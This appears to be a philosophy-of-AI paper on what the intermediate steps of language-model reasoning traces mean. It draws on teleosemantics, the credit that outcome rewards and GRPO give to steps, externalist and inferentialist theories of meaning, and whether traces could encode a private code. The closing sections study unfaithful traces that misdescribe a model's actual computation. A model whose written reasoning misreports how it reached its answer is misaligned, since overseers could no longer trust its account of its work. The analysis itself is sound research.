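Rumfitt shows how easily we can overlook this. An urn contains 40 big marbles, 30 of them red, and 60 small marbles, 10 of them red. Someone draws a marble at random and hides it under a cup. We can correctly say that if the marble is big, it is likely red. We can also correctly say that the marble is not likely red, because only 40 of the 100 marbles are. Yet it doesn't follow that the marble isn't big. When we suppose the marble is big, "likely red" concerns only the big marbles, but without that supposition it concerns the whole urn. Lean records the hypotheses in force at each point in a proof, but a reader of an ordinary trace has to work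 them out.

Someone who argues by cases also relies on the claim that the cases cover every possibility, and often doesn't write it down. Rumfitt discusses two ideas from the philosopher Michael Dummett that could explain where such a claim gets its content. One is that a statement's content comes from the grounds for asserting it. This is awkward for "A or B", because we often have grounds for it without having grounds for either part. For instance, we know that x is below 1, between 1 and 4 inclusive, or above 4, without knowing which. The other idea is that a statement's content comes from what we can do with it once we accept it. If we accept "A or B", we can conclude anything that follows from A and also from B. This fits case splits well, since we use the claim that the cases cover every possibility when we move from the separate cases to a conclusion about every x.

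In Trace C, the model moves from two cases to a conclusion about every x, so it seems to assume that no x is below 1, which is false. But its answer requires only the weaker assumption that no x below 1 gives a smaller value, which is true. If we add c|x| to the expression, with c ≥ 0, the two cases give a least value of 3 + c. This is correct when c is at most 2, but for larger c the least value is 5, at x = 0. The model's answer is therefore wrong exactly when the weaker assumption is false, so its results on these problems give us no reason to attribute the stronger assumption to it.

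It would be more informative to ask for every x at which the original expression equals 5. The right answer is 0 and 5. If the model believes its two cases cover everything, it will find only 5. If it left out the third case because that case couldn't affect the minimum, it will include the case here and find both.

Rumfitt doubts that Dummett's second idea can work as a general theory. We can trace the consequences of a complex statement down to simple ones, but the content of the simple ones must come from actions. Actions depend on the person's desires and other beliefs as well. Someone who believes it is raining may put on a hat, but Dr Johnson is said to have stood bareheaded in the rain in the market-place as a penance. Dummett suggested that the content could be a function from desires and other beliefs to actions, but to use this function we would already need to know the contents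 of those other beliefs. The problem is smaller for a model trained on outcomes, because the marking program fixes the aim, but we still have to interpret all the other steps.

### Abandoned attempts and self-checks

Some of the false steps in the physics study were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or repaired. Once the model stops relying on a step, its final answer isn't based on that step in the way success semantics requires.

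Suppose a trace begins, "Perhaps the least value is at 0, which gives 5," and the model then calculates that x = 1 gives 3. The guess is a supposition that this one line refutes, and it contributes only the conclusion that the least value isn't at 0. That conclusion is an ordinary result about the problem, so it can have a condition in the usual way.

A model often gives up an approach without refuting it, writing something like "this won't work, so I'll try something else". Changing approach is a good decision if the new one is more likely to succeed, so that could be the remark's condition, although in English it means that the old approach will fail. For example, if the old approach would have succeeded in 40% of attempts and the new one in 90%, the model was right to change, even though the old approach could well have worked.

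Self-checks raise a different problem, because a check that passes often changes nothing. If the model checks Trace B by substituting 2.5 again and gets 3, it keeps its answer. The step advantage may be zero, but the check could still have mattered if the model would have revised its answer on getting a different number. The model can have this disposition even if nothing triggers it, just as salt is soluble even when dry. We might then read the check as the conditional "if I made a slip, the numbers won't match". Whether the model made a slip is contingent, so this conditional avoids the problem with impossible suppositions, and we can test it by inserting slips into the working.

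Zhao and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and in some cases the models ignored their own correct checks. Even a model that responds to its checks may use one that can't reveal the mistake. Substituting 2.5 could expose an arithmetic slip in Trace B, but showing that "only" is wrong would require trying another value, such as 2.

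## What makes a middle step represent one thing rather than another?

So far we have looked for a step's truth condition in what a model would do with the step, but this often leaves several candidates. When a model working on |x−1| + |x−4| writes "the minimum is at 2.5", the number 2.5 could stand for the midpoint of 1 and 4, a point where the expression is smallest, or a number between 1 and 4. Philosophers in a tradition called teleosemantics would choose among these by looking at the model's past. They hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that it gets this function from the evolution, learning or training that preserved it.

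The appeal to function is meant to explain how a state can be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that causes and correlations alone can't determine what a state represents (Landau and Keren, 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when she sees a horse in poor light. If the pattern represented "a dog, or a horse in poor light", which it correlates with perfectly, it would never be wrong. But if it persisted because it helped people deal with dogs, its function is to track dogs, and it is wrong when a horse triggers it.

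### Shea's account

The philosopher Nicholas Shea develops a version of this idea in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that covers artificial networks as well as brains. He calls an outcome a task function of a system if the system achieves it across a range of inputs and conditions, and if evolution, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival has stabilised the behaviour that produces it. Giving right answers to mathematics problems should therefore be a task function of a model trained on outcome rewards.

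The system performs its task by running an algorithm over internal components that correlate with conditions in the world. A component in state F carries information about a condition G if F makes G more or less probable. The correlation must hold for the same underlying reason across the cases the system meets, so that it can extend to new ones. Someone who knows that trees add a ring each year can tell the age of a tree with 42 rings without having counted exactly that many before.

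Every component correlates with many conditions, so Shea looks for the correlations that explain the system's success. For example, certain cells in a frog's retina fire at little black things, and the frog snaps at them. The cells' correlation with nutritious flying objects directly explains why evolution preserved this mechanism, whereas their correlation with little black things explains it only if we add that such things tend to be nutritious insects. When a correlation explains success directly, Shea calls it unmediated explanatory information, or UE information. He claims that a component represents any condition about which it carries UE information, so the frog's cells represent nutritious flying objects.

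Shea argues that content can depend on explanation without depending on the explainer's interests, because causal explanations describe objective relations, in this case between a correlation and the behaviour it helped to stabilise. He accepts that if he is wrong about this, content would depend on our interests, but so would causal explanation in every other science.

Shea also gives a test for finding UE information. We list the natural conditions that correlate with a component, strengthen or weaken each correlation while holding everything else fixed, and see how the system's chance of performing its task changes. The best candidate is the correlation that helps most when strengthened and does most harm when weakened. The test can go wrong, and Shea does not make it part of his definition of content.

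### A network that sorts objects

Shea tries the test on ALCOVE, a 1992 neural network model. Suppose it has learned from feedback to put objects into box A or box B according to their category. Its input nodes respond to features such as brightness and size, and its output nodes respond to the category. Each node in the hidden layer between them responds to a particular object from training, which Shea calls an exemplar.

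When the hidden node for exemplar 1 is active, the object is more likely to look like exemplar 1, to be exemplar 1, to belong to category A, and to end up in box A. The test gives clear results for the outer layers. For input nodes, sorting improves most when we reduce noise in their link to visual features, and for output nodes, in their link to categories. At the hidden layer, the test does not distinguish between "this is exemplar 1" and "this belongs to category A". If the node for exemplar 1 responds to exemplar 2 by mistake, and both belong to category A, the object still goes into the right box. Only confusions between categories cause errors, and strengthening either correlation removes those, so both changes improve sorting equally.

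Shea chooses between the two assignments by asking which better explains how the network works. If the hidden nodes represent exemplars, the network goes from features to an individual object and then to its category. If they represent categories, the network registers the category twice, and the explanation leaves out a step the network takes. He concludes that the hidden nodes represent exemplars.

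The other half of the test arguably favours the category, though. If we weakened a node's correlation with its exemplar by swapping exemplars within category A, the sorting would be just as good, whereas any loss of correlation with the category would make it worse. Shea's conclusion therefore rests on his argument about explanation and gets little support from the test.

### The same test on a lemma

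Suppose a model solves problems of the form "find the least value of |x−a| + |x−b|" by writing "the minimum is at m" and giving the value at m as its answer. The answer is right whenever m lies between a and b, inclusive. In 100 problems, the model writes the midpoint 80 times, some other point between a and b 15 times, and a point outside them 5 times. We can then change the m it writes and count the right answers.

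| What we change | Step gives the midpoint | Step gives a place of least value | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Move every other point to the midpoint | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move only the outside points, to places inside but off the midpoint | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Move 10 midpoints to other places inside | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| Move 10 midpoints outside | 70 | 85 | 85 |

Making either correlation perfect gives 100 right answers, as in ALCOVE. But in every row, the number of right answers equals the number of places of least value, so the test as a whole favours the reading that the step represents a place of least value. Shea's account of explanation supports the same reading this time. If we say the step represents the midpoint, our explanation has to add that the midpoint is always a place of least value, just as we had to add that little black things tend to be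 insects.

We still have to explain how the model finds such a place. If the trace contains the earlier line "(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5", that line represents the midpoint and the next represents a place of least value, although both contain the same number. Shea's account allows this because it assigns contents to all of an algorithm's components together.

The philosopher Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics gives a different result. She held that a perceptual state represents the feature it has the function of responding to. Toads have states that fire at small, dark, moving objects, and for Neander that is what these states represent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends her view to language models, on the grounds that training selects weights for their role in reducing error, much as evolution selects traits. If a calculation of the midpoint produces our step, the step probably represents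 the midpoint on this view.

The two views differ less when a model uses the same state for several tasks. Shea discusses a brain area that seems to track how many tones, flashes or objects a person has just perceived. He argues that it represents number in general, rather than the number of tones in one task and of flashes in another, because this better explains how people compare numbers across the senses. Similarly, if a model uses the same activation pattern to find least values, bisect line segments and average two marks, the better explanation becomes that the pattern represents the midpoint.

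Some ambiguity may remain, and Shea accepts this. He describes a simple robot that moves along a line to a charging point. He says it is indeterminate whether one of its states represents the location of a charging point or of a place worth reaching, because the robot never meets a case where the two differ. In our problems, "a place of least value" and "a number between a and b, inclusive" always pick out the same numbers. Training on problems such as 2|x−1| + |x−4|, which has its least value only at 1, would separate them.

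General lemmas are harder to interpret using the definition of correlational information. The lemma that n is even whenever n² is even holds in every problem, so its probability is 1 whether or not the model writes it, and writing it carries no correlational information about its truth. Writing it may correlate with the problem being solvable by an argument about even numbers. If that correlation explains the model's success, the lemma's content would be closer to "an argument about even numbers will work here". Shea also allows content to come from structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things they represent, and this might suit general lemmas better.

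Shea set beliefs and desires aside as harder cases when he developed his account. The states he had in mind are more like activation patterns than like the sentences of a trace, so we go beyond his claims when we apply his account to those sentences.

### The model as its own reader

More traditional versions of teleosemantics, such as Ruth Millikan's, rely on a consumer, a part of the system (or another animal) that uses the representation. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose angle to the vertical matches the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. The consumers are the bees that watch the dance and fly off. In the past, such flights served their function when there was nectar in the direction matching the dance, so the dance represents nectar in that direction.

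In a trace, the nearest equivalent of a consumer is the model itself. It produces each token in a separate pass through the network, and each pass processes the text so far, so a step's consumers would be the later passes. This fits the theory fairly well, because the passes are distinct events and a step affects later ones much as the dance affects other bees.

But many passes use the same step, often for different purposes. One may substitute 2.5 into |x−1|, another may check the result, and a third may write the conclusion. Animal signals can also have two uses, as when a chicken's call warns other chickens of a predator and shows the predator that it has been seen. The problem is greater in a trace because most passes produce only more text, whose function depends on later passes, and so on until the end. Shea points out that multiple stages and feedback loops make it very hard to find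 a single consumer for each representation. His own account doesn't need one, because it bases content on how all the components together explain success.

Training on outcomes also changes how the model writes a step and how later passes use it at the same time, because both depend on the same weights. Suppose the later passes came to respond to "the minimum is at 2.5" by subtracting the smaller number in the problem from the larger one. The model would still write the same words and answer 3, but the later passes would now use the step as a cue to subtract. On a consumer-based theory, the step would then no longer represent that the minimum is at 2.5.

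### What a reward on the answer selects

All these theories rely on a learning history, so we need to know what outcome rewards select. An outcome reward gives every token in a response the same credit, but averaged over many responses, each step gets credit in proportion to its step advantage.

To see why, let J be the model's average reward and π(a | s) the probability that it writes step a after prefix s. The basic rule of policy-gradient training, the family of methods to which GRPO belongs, is:

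∇J = E[ Σ R × ∇log π(aₖ | sₖ) ]

The sum runs over the steps of a response, and E is the average over the responses the model writes. The term ∇log π(aₖ | sₖ) is the change in the weights that would make step k more likely, and the response's reward, R, scales that change. The log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in the response gets the same R.

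Now consider all the responses in which the model reaches prefix s and then writes a. Some are right and some are wrong, and their average reward is Q(s, a). On average, then, the push towards a is proportional to Q(s, a). We can subtract V(s) from this without changing the total, because the probabilities of everything the model might write after s always add up to 1:

Σ π(a | s) × ∇log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

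Subtracting the same number from every option therefore makes no difference on average, and we get:

∇J = E[ Σ (Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)) × ∇log π(aₖ | sₖ) ]

The expression in brackets is the step advantage.

Suppose that at some point a model writes one of two lemmas equally often. The first leads to a right answer 90% of the time and the second 70% of the time, so V = 0.8 and the lemmas' advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. With the average reward as the baseline, each token in a response gets 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 if the answer is right and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 if it is wrong. Averaged over many responses, the first lemma gets 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = +0.1 and the second gets 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.1, which are their advantages.

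This calculation does not depend on whether a lemma is true. If the first lemma is false and the second is true, training favours the false one. If both a true lemma and a false one lead to right answers 90% of the time, both have an advantage of zero, and training does not select against the false one. Now suppose that one training problem in ten asks how many whole numbers give the least value, and that the false lemma always fails on it while the true one still succeeds 90% of the time. On those problems the advantage is +0.45 for the true lemma and −0.45 for the false one, or +0.045 and −0.045 averaged over all problems. Training then favours the true lemma.

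A lemma's advantage shrinks as the model writes it more often. Once the model writes the 90% lemma nine times out of ten, V rises to 0.88 and the lemma's advantage falls to +0.02. When the model always writes it, the advantage is zero. On a historical theory of function, the lemma can still have a function, because training once favoured it over an alternative. But if the model already wrote it every time when outcome training began, perhaps because it had learned to do so from human text, outcome rewards never selected it.

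GRPO only approximates this calculation. Because it divides by the standard deviation, it multiplies all the advantages on a problem by a factor that depends on the problem's difficulty. With groups of eight, the factor is about 1.9 for a problem that the model solves half the time and 2.5 for one that it solves 95% of the time, so a step with the same advantage gets about a third more credit on the easier problem. The two lemmas get average credits of about +0.21 and −0.21 with groups of this size. GRPO also averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a long response has less influence.

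With clipping, the average push on a token is no longer proportional to the step advantage. If the cap is 1.2, a token whose probability has already risen by 20% gets no further push from right responses in that batch, but wrong responses can still push it down. Two lemmas with advantages of +0.1 and +0.4 may therefore both stop at the same cap.

A single update also draws on only a few responses, so the credit it gives a step can differ greatly from the average. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, estimated the advantages of 30,000 steps by Qwen3-1.7B, using 128 continuations from each prefix. In right responses, the estimate was positive for 51.6% of steps, zero for 15.9% and negative for 32.6%. GRPO would have given all of these steps positive credit, as long as some other response in the group was wrong. Many of the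 signs may be sampling noise, since the average estimate in right responses was only +0.032, and the difference between two estimates from 128 continuations each can have a standard error of about 0.06.

He and Li's training method gives more credit to steps that raise the model's probability of the reference answer. This makes the credit more precise, but it still depends on the answer, so a false lemma that made the right answer more probable would get extra credit.

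### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a property from selection *of* the things that have it. He described a toy that sorts balls by passing them through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their colour doesn't affect whether they get through.

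Idle steps are like the colour of the balls. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time whether or not it writes "let me think about this carefully". The phrase gets +0.2 in right responses and −0.8 in wrong ones, which average to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. When the phrase occurs in a right response, training makes it more likely along with everything else, so there is selection of the phrase but no selection for it, because the model would have done just as well without it. The phrase may still become more or less common by chance, or because a change that strengthens a useful step affects the same weights. On a selection theory, this history therefore gives it no content.

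A phrase can occur mostly in correct responses without training selecting for it. Suppose a model writes "this is straightforward" mainly on easy problems. The phrase will then correlate strongly with success across the training set. But GRPO compares each response only with others to the same problem, so the problem being easy doesn't reinforce the phrase.

The distinction also applies within a step. In the step "the minimum occurs only at the midpoint", training on simple problems selects for substituting the midpoint, and the word "only" is a by-product.

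Early in training, a case split may raise a model's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8. Later, the model may learn to compute the answer immediately but still write the case split. The step advantage of the case split is then zero, although training once selected for it. Whether it keeps its content depends on how much of the training history a theory of content includes.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary that shares its main title with Shea's book, Rupert (2021) objects to tying content to success at all. Cognitive scientists want to explain patterns of behaviour, many of which are neither successes nor failures. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to say "lamp" when asked to name furniture. An explanation of this will probably mention representations, but it is hard to see what would count as success. Idle steps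 raise the same problem. If a model remarks that a problem resembles a famous theorem and then doesn't use the theorem, we might want to explain the remark by what some internal state represents, even though that state did not contribute to the answer.

Rupert also doubts that brains compute functions precisely enough for success to determine content, and he calls it an ambitious hope that reinforcement will assign credit well enough. Outcome training at least defines success precisely. But noise in individual updates and the effects of clipping support his doubt about credit, since the training history that shaped a model may differ from the one the average describes.

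### Functions that reach beyond text

A model's states might have functions and still represent nothing except text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models can also represent the world. For a state to represent something in the world, they say, it must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and have a history that gives it the function of doing so. Models can meet the first requirement because they learn from text written by people who deal with the world. For the second, the paper relies mainly on training after the initial stage of learning to predict text. When human raters reward truthful answers, success depends on the facts. States that help the model give true answers then persist because of the information they carry, as Coelho Mollo and Millière put it in a 2026 post about the paper.

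Outcome rewards in mathematics also depend on whether the answer is right, so the same argument applies at least to the state behind the final answer. The argument is harder to extend to the middle steps, because the reward doesn't depend on whether they are true. Under the stricter requirement in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), a function such as giving right answers must concern particular things in the world, and the model must fulfil it through a mapping between its internal states and those things. In a model that has already computed 4 − 1 = 3, the case split in Trace A would not meet this requirement.

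Numbers also have no causes or effects, so a state can't carry information about them through a causal chain. The nearest equivalent may be a board game, where Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that a model trained only to predict legal moves could develop states whose function is to track the board. They also think words such as "and" and "or" may get their meaning entirely from their relations to other expressions. If so, the connectives in a trace could have content without meeting either requirement.

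Researchers have found that activation patterns for colour words mirror the similarities between colours, and that those for places mirror a map. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cautions that such correspondences are easy to find and that the model may not use them. Even if it does use one, it may be responding to patterns in text that happen to resemble the world. Williams therefore asks whether later processing is sensitive to the internal structure of the activations, and whether the model's success depends on how well that structure matches what it supposedly represents.

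What counts as success depends in turn on how the model was trained. Suppose the capital of Poland moved to Kraków but most people went on writing "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict text would succeed by answering "Warsaw", while one trained to give true answers would fail if it gave that answer. According to Williams, preference training selects against false answers *because* they are false, whereas text prediction selects against improbable ones. Outcome rewards in mathematics resemble preference training in this respect, but only for the final answer.

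Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to better match the world, and separately to better match the statistics of text, to see which adjustment improves its answers more. For capitals, the facts and the text statistics differ when people mention another city more often than the capital, as they may with Sydney and Australia. For numbers, we could compare their order on the number line with how often people write them, since 100 is much more common than 97.

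In the closest existing experiment, researchers pushed activations for place names away from the correct latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming the country. Williams notes that the researchers didn't compare this with the effect of text statistics, and that they judged the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

### Tests for information, use and error

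In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) set out tests for whether a state represents a feature, using grammar as their example. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model must choose "are", because the subject is plural. To test whether the model has this information, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. To test whether the model uses the information, they remove or alter it and see whether the model chooses the wrong verb. The second test is needed because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

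Once a theory has supplied a candidate for what a state represents, researchers can test whether the state is in error. When the model chooses a plural verb for a singular subject, they check whether the probe reads the subject as plural. If it does, they change the activations so that the probe reads "singular". If the model then chooses the right verb, that is evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner stress that the information and use tests can't show by themselves that a state is the kind of thing that can be wrong. That requires a theory of the state's function, which will usually rest on its history of selection.

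We can run all three tests on the text of a trace. Take the step "the minimum is at 2.5". For the information test, we change the problem and see whether the number the model writes follows the midpoint or the location of the minimum. For the use test, we could replace 2.5 with 7. A model that uses the step without correcting the error will answer |7−1| + |7−4| = 9, while one that treats the step as a cue to subtract will still answer 3.

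The error test helps separate the two candidates. If we replace 2.5 with 2, the answer is still 3. If the step represents the midpoint, it is now false yet harmless. If it represents a point where the value is lowest, it is still true, and the only false versions are those that lead to wrong answers, as in the table above. The test gives the same result as Shea's here, but it identifies what this kind of problem has selected for, and a model trained on a broader range might use the same words differently. To apply the test to a released model, we would need to know which problems the model was trained on.

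## Do the steps mean what their words say?

A model learns the words "minimum", "midpoint" and "only" from human text, before it is trained with rewards for correct final answers. If the words keep their ordinary meanings, the midpoint lemma means what an English reader takes it to mean, whatever the later training selected. But the way the model uses the lemma could also give it a meaning, which could differ from the ordinary one.

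### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two copies of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Ants trace one in the sand by chance. Luke, who has just read the sentence in a one-line article, sends the other in a text message. The ants' pattern means nothing, but Luke's message is false, because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's only real belief about Peano fits Gödel better, but his message is still about Peano because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

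This view, called externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "beech" to refer to beeches, because she means the trees that experts call beeches.

The text a language model is trained on has the same kind of history, so a model's "Peano" might refer to Peano even though the model has no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community, and they aren't convinced by the usual arguments that it doesn't.

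Inherited meaning would solve several earlier problems. "Only" would keep its ordinary meaning even in a model that never relies on it, so the midpoint lemma would be false in every model that writes it. "Suppose √2 = p/q" would have its English truth condition, even though the proof succeeds because the supposition is false. Lemmas about even numbers and about primes would differ in content because their words differ. But inheritance only passes meaning on, so it doesn't explain how the word "midpoint" first got its meaning.

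Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how a sentence nobody has written before could inherit a meaning as a whole. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. A program that picks single words at random from a library also copies meaningful words, but if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. They argue that modern models differ from this program because whether they write intelligible text depends on whether their training text is intelligible, so a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. The sentences needn't be true, so a false lemma can inherit its meaning just as a true one can.

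Two other philosophers reach similar conclusions. According to Millière and Buckner, Emma Borg argues that deference to the linguistic community is enough to give a model's sentences their standard content, even though the model lacks the kind of intentionality that agency requires. Pepp says in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that a model's words get their meaning only from the language, while human words also get meaning from the speaker's beliefs and intentions.

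None of this explains how the letters in a trace get their meaning. In the manatee problem, m stood for the number of organs in a manatee, but no history connects the letter m with manatees. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. In their example, GPT-4 made up the name "Marion Starlight" for a historical figure whose life, as the model described it, was that of Robespierre. They consider whether such a name could get its reference from the intentions of the model's creators, users or readers, and find difficulties with each. They suggest that the model itself may have beliefs and intentions, at least if having them just means that attributing them to the model explains its behaviour well.

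How a letter is used in a trace may be enough to determine what it means. If the model writes m = Q + w and then multiplies m by the number of manatees to get the number of organs in a marsh, m stands for organs per manatee.

### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject inherited meaning in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models don't have them. Suppose Sita thinks a flying mammal is stuck in the window and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant.

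Mathematics has similar ambiguities. "log 8 = 3" is true if the logarithm has base 2 and false if it has base 10. People have used "log" both ways, so past usage doesn't show which base a model means. The next line of the trace might show this, for example if it is "since 2³ = 8".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that Kripke himself required speakers to intend to use a name as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so their use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can be very slight, like that of a child who has never thought about reference, and they leave open whether models have it.

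Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack even these implicit intentions. One reason is that training only teaches a model to predict tokens. Another is that the model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about.

Neither reason is very strong when applied to a reasoning trace. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* explains that a transformer starts with a fixed vector for each word but then adjusts it to the surrounding text, so "bat" in a cricket report ends up with a different vector from "bat" in a book about caves. Millière and Buckner call the argument from the prediction task a "redescription fallacy", because the objective used to train a system is not a complete description of what the system does. That argument is also weaker here because training on right answers isn't training to predict text.

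Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a speaker implicitly intends to assert something if her thought of it explains what she says, which makes such intentions possible to look for. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, when a model wrote out its working, each intermediate value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it down. If those activations represent the value and cause the model to write it, they do much of what an implicit intention is supposed to do.

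Millière and Buckner report two proposals from other philosophers that drop the requirement. Koch argues that a model's design ensures continuity with past usage, which was the purpose of Kripke's condition. Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a word's reference. On either view, the model could still come to use a word differently from the people who wrote its training text.

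### Meaning from inference

Some accounts find meaning in the relations between expressions and ignore reference. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) classifies views about language models partly by whether they credit the models with inferential or referential meaning. According to Millière and Buckner, the best-known inferential proposal comes from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. For example, "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Human text is full of evidence about these roles, so a model could learn them without contact with the world.

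Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, base a similar view on the work of Robert Brandom, who also raised the problem of the leaking flask. Brandom explains meaning through the norms that govern inferences, so Arai and Tsugawa don't have to settle whether models have intentions. But they also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, partly based on training with human ratings. That theory suits mathematics badly, because even if people agreed that 2.5 was the only minimum of |x−1| + |x−4|, they would be wrong.

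Millière and Buckner raise three general difficulties. If meaning depends on a whole network of inferences, changing any part of the network could change every meaning. Truth conditions are hard to derive from relations between symbols. And the statistical patterns a model learns may only imitate inferential roles.

We can partly investigate the last difficulty with traces because they contain written inferences. If a model concludes from the midpoint lemma that no whole number gives the least value, it is using "only" in the ordinary way. Under success semantics, we also had to ask what would make that answer right, but on an inferential account it is enough that the model draws the conclusion.

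### The trace as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model producing text to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds she forgets everything that has happened since she came in, and in each interval she can read the board and add one word. To solve the problem, she has to write down whatever she will need later. She could use abbreviations or a private code, and she might do several sums in her head and write only the last result, so a visitor could easily misunderstand the board.

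A model is in a similar position. If S₀ is the user's question and M is the function that the network computes, each pass adds one token to the text:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ followed by M(Sₖ)

The next pass receives only this longer text. In practice the software stores many of the network's internal activations to save time, but these add no information because the network could recompute them exactly from the text. Levy and colleagues therefore regard the trace as the state of a computation, the stored information that the next step needs. On their view, it matters how later passes decode a token, which may not be how a human reader would.

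The text needn't state every intermediate result. In the experiments with dots, the network computed intermediate numbers from the question without writing them, and any later pass could compute them again. So the text determines everything available to the next pass, but some of it may not be written there for a reader to find.

### Ten too many

Levy and colleagues show how a state can differ from its ordinary reading by using the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in many counting problems. It begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, we multiply the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-last, and so on to the end of the list, and add the products. After 1, 1, 2, 5, the next is

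1×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 5×1 = 14.

An ordinary program stores the numbers as it calculates them, in this case 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Levy and colleagues invent a program that adds 10 to each number before storing it, so it stores 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from every stored number before doing the usual calculation. At the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and correctly answers 42, even though every stored number is 10 too large.

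What does the "15" in this list mean? The accounts we have discussed give different answers.

| Account | Content of "15" | Is the entry true? |
|---|---|---|
| Words keep their public meaning, with no intention needed | The fourth number is fifteen | No |
| Words keep their public meaning only if the user intends to conform | Not fifteen, so a new meaning or none | Yes, or neither |
| Meaning needs intentions, and the program has none | None | Neither |
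| Meaning comes from inferential role | The fourth number is five | Yes |
| Meaning comes from the conditions of success | The fourth number is five | Yes |

We can test the last two answers by changing the entry. If we replace 15 with 16, the program treats the fourth number as six. It then gets 16 for the fifth number and 48 for the sixth, as the ordinary program would if its fourth entry were 6. If we "correct" 15 to 5, the program treats it as −5 and ends up with −18. Reading "15" as fifteen explains neither result. Taken at face value, the entries 11, 11, 12, 15 would give 594 as the next number.

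The first row of the table is therefore hard to defend here. The program's "15" is like the aardvark called Napoleon, since the numeral has its usual shape but a new use. Someone who thinks meaning comes only from the language could reply that the program writes in a language where numerals stand for numbers ten smaller than usual. But then something has to determine which language it is using. In a similar example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention settles which variety she is speaking. For the program, the obvious candidate is how it uses the numerals.

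We could also appeal to the designer's intentions to determine what a step means. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a very precise thermometer can report a temperature nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its readings to stand for temperatures. Whoever wrote the Catalan program presumably intended "15" to stand for five. But if a model learned such a code from outcome rewards, no designer would have chosen it.

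For models, a word's inherited meaning seems to be a reasonable starting point that the model's use can override. If a model writes "5" for the fourth Catalan number and then calculates as if it were five, we have no reason to look for another meaning. Use may leave some questions open, such as whether "only" makes a difference, and for those it is more plausible to rely on the word's history. But this is a judgement about which explanation is better, and an externalist could insist that mistaken use doesn't change what a word means.

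### New meanings and unfaithful descriptions

Levy and colleagues use the Catalan example to argue that a trace can fail to explain how a model reached its answer. But a trace can fail to describe the computation without any change in what its words mean, and the reverse is also possible.

The list 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 has an unusual meaning, but anyone who knows the code can read it as an accurate record of the program's intermediate results. When a model writes Trace A after working out 4 − 1 = 3, the trace is unfaithful even though its words have their ordinary meanings.

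A trace can misdescribe a computation only if its words mean something. A row of dots can't misdescribe anything, and neither can a phrase that only cues the model to subtract. So evidence that traces are unfaithful doesn't show that their words have lost their ordinary meanings, and it often depends on reading those words in the ordinary way.

Levy and colleagues doubt that models and readers share a meaning, partly because of studies in which models disregarded details of their own text, and others in which models gave right answers after irrelevant text. These studies are weaker evidence for a private code than they may seem, because a model that ignores a number isn't reading it as another number. To show that a model uses a code, we would need a case like the 16 that led to 48, where changing the text changes the answer in a systematic way that the ordinary reading can't explain.

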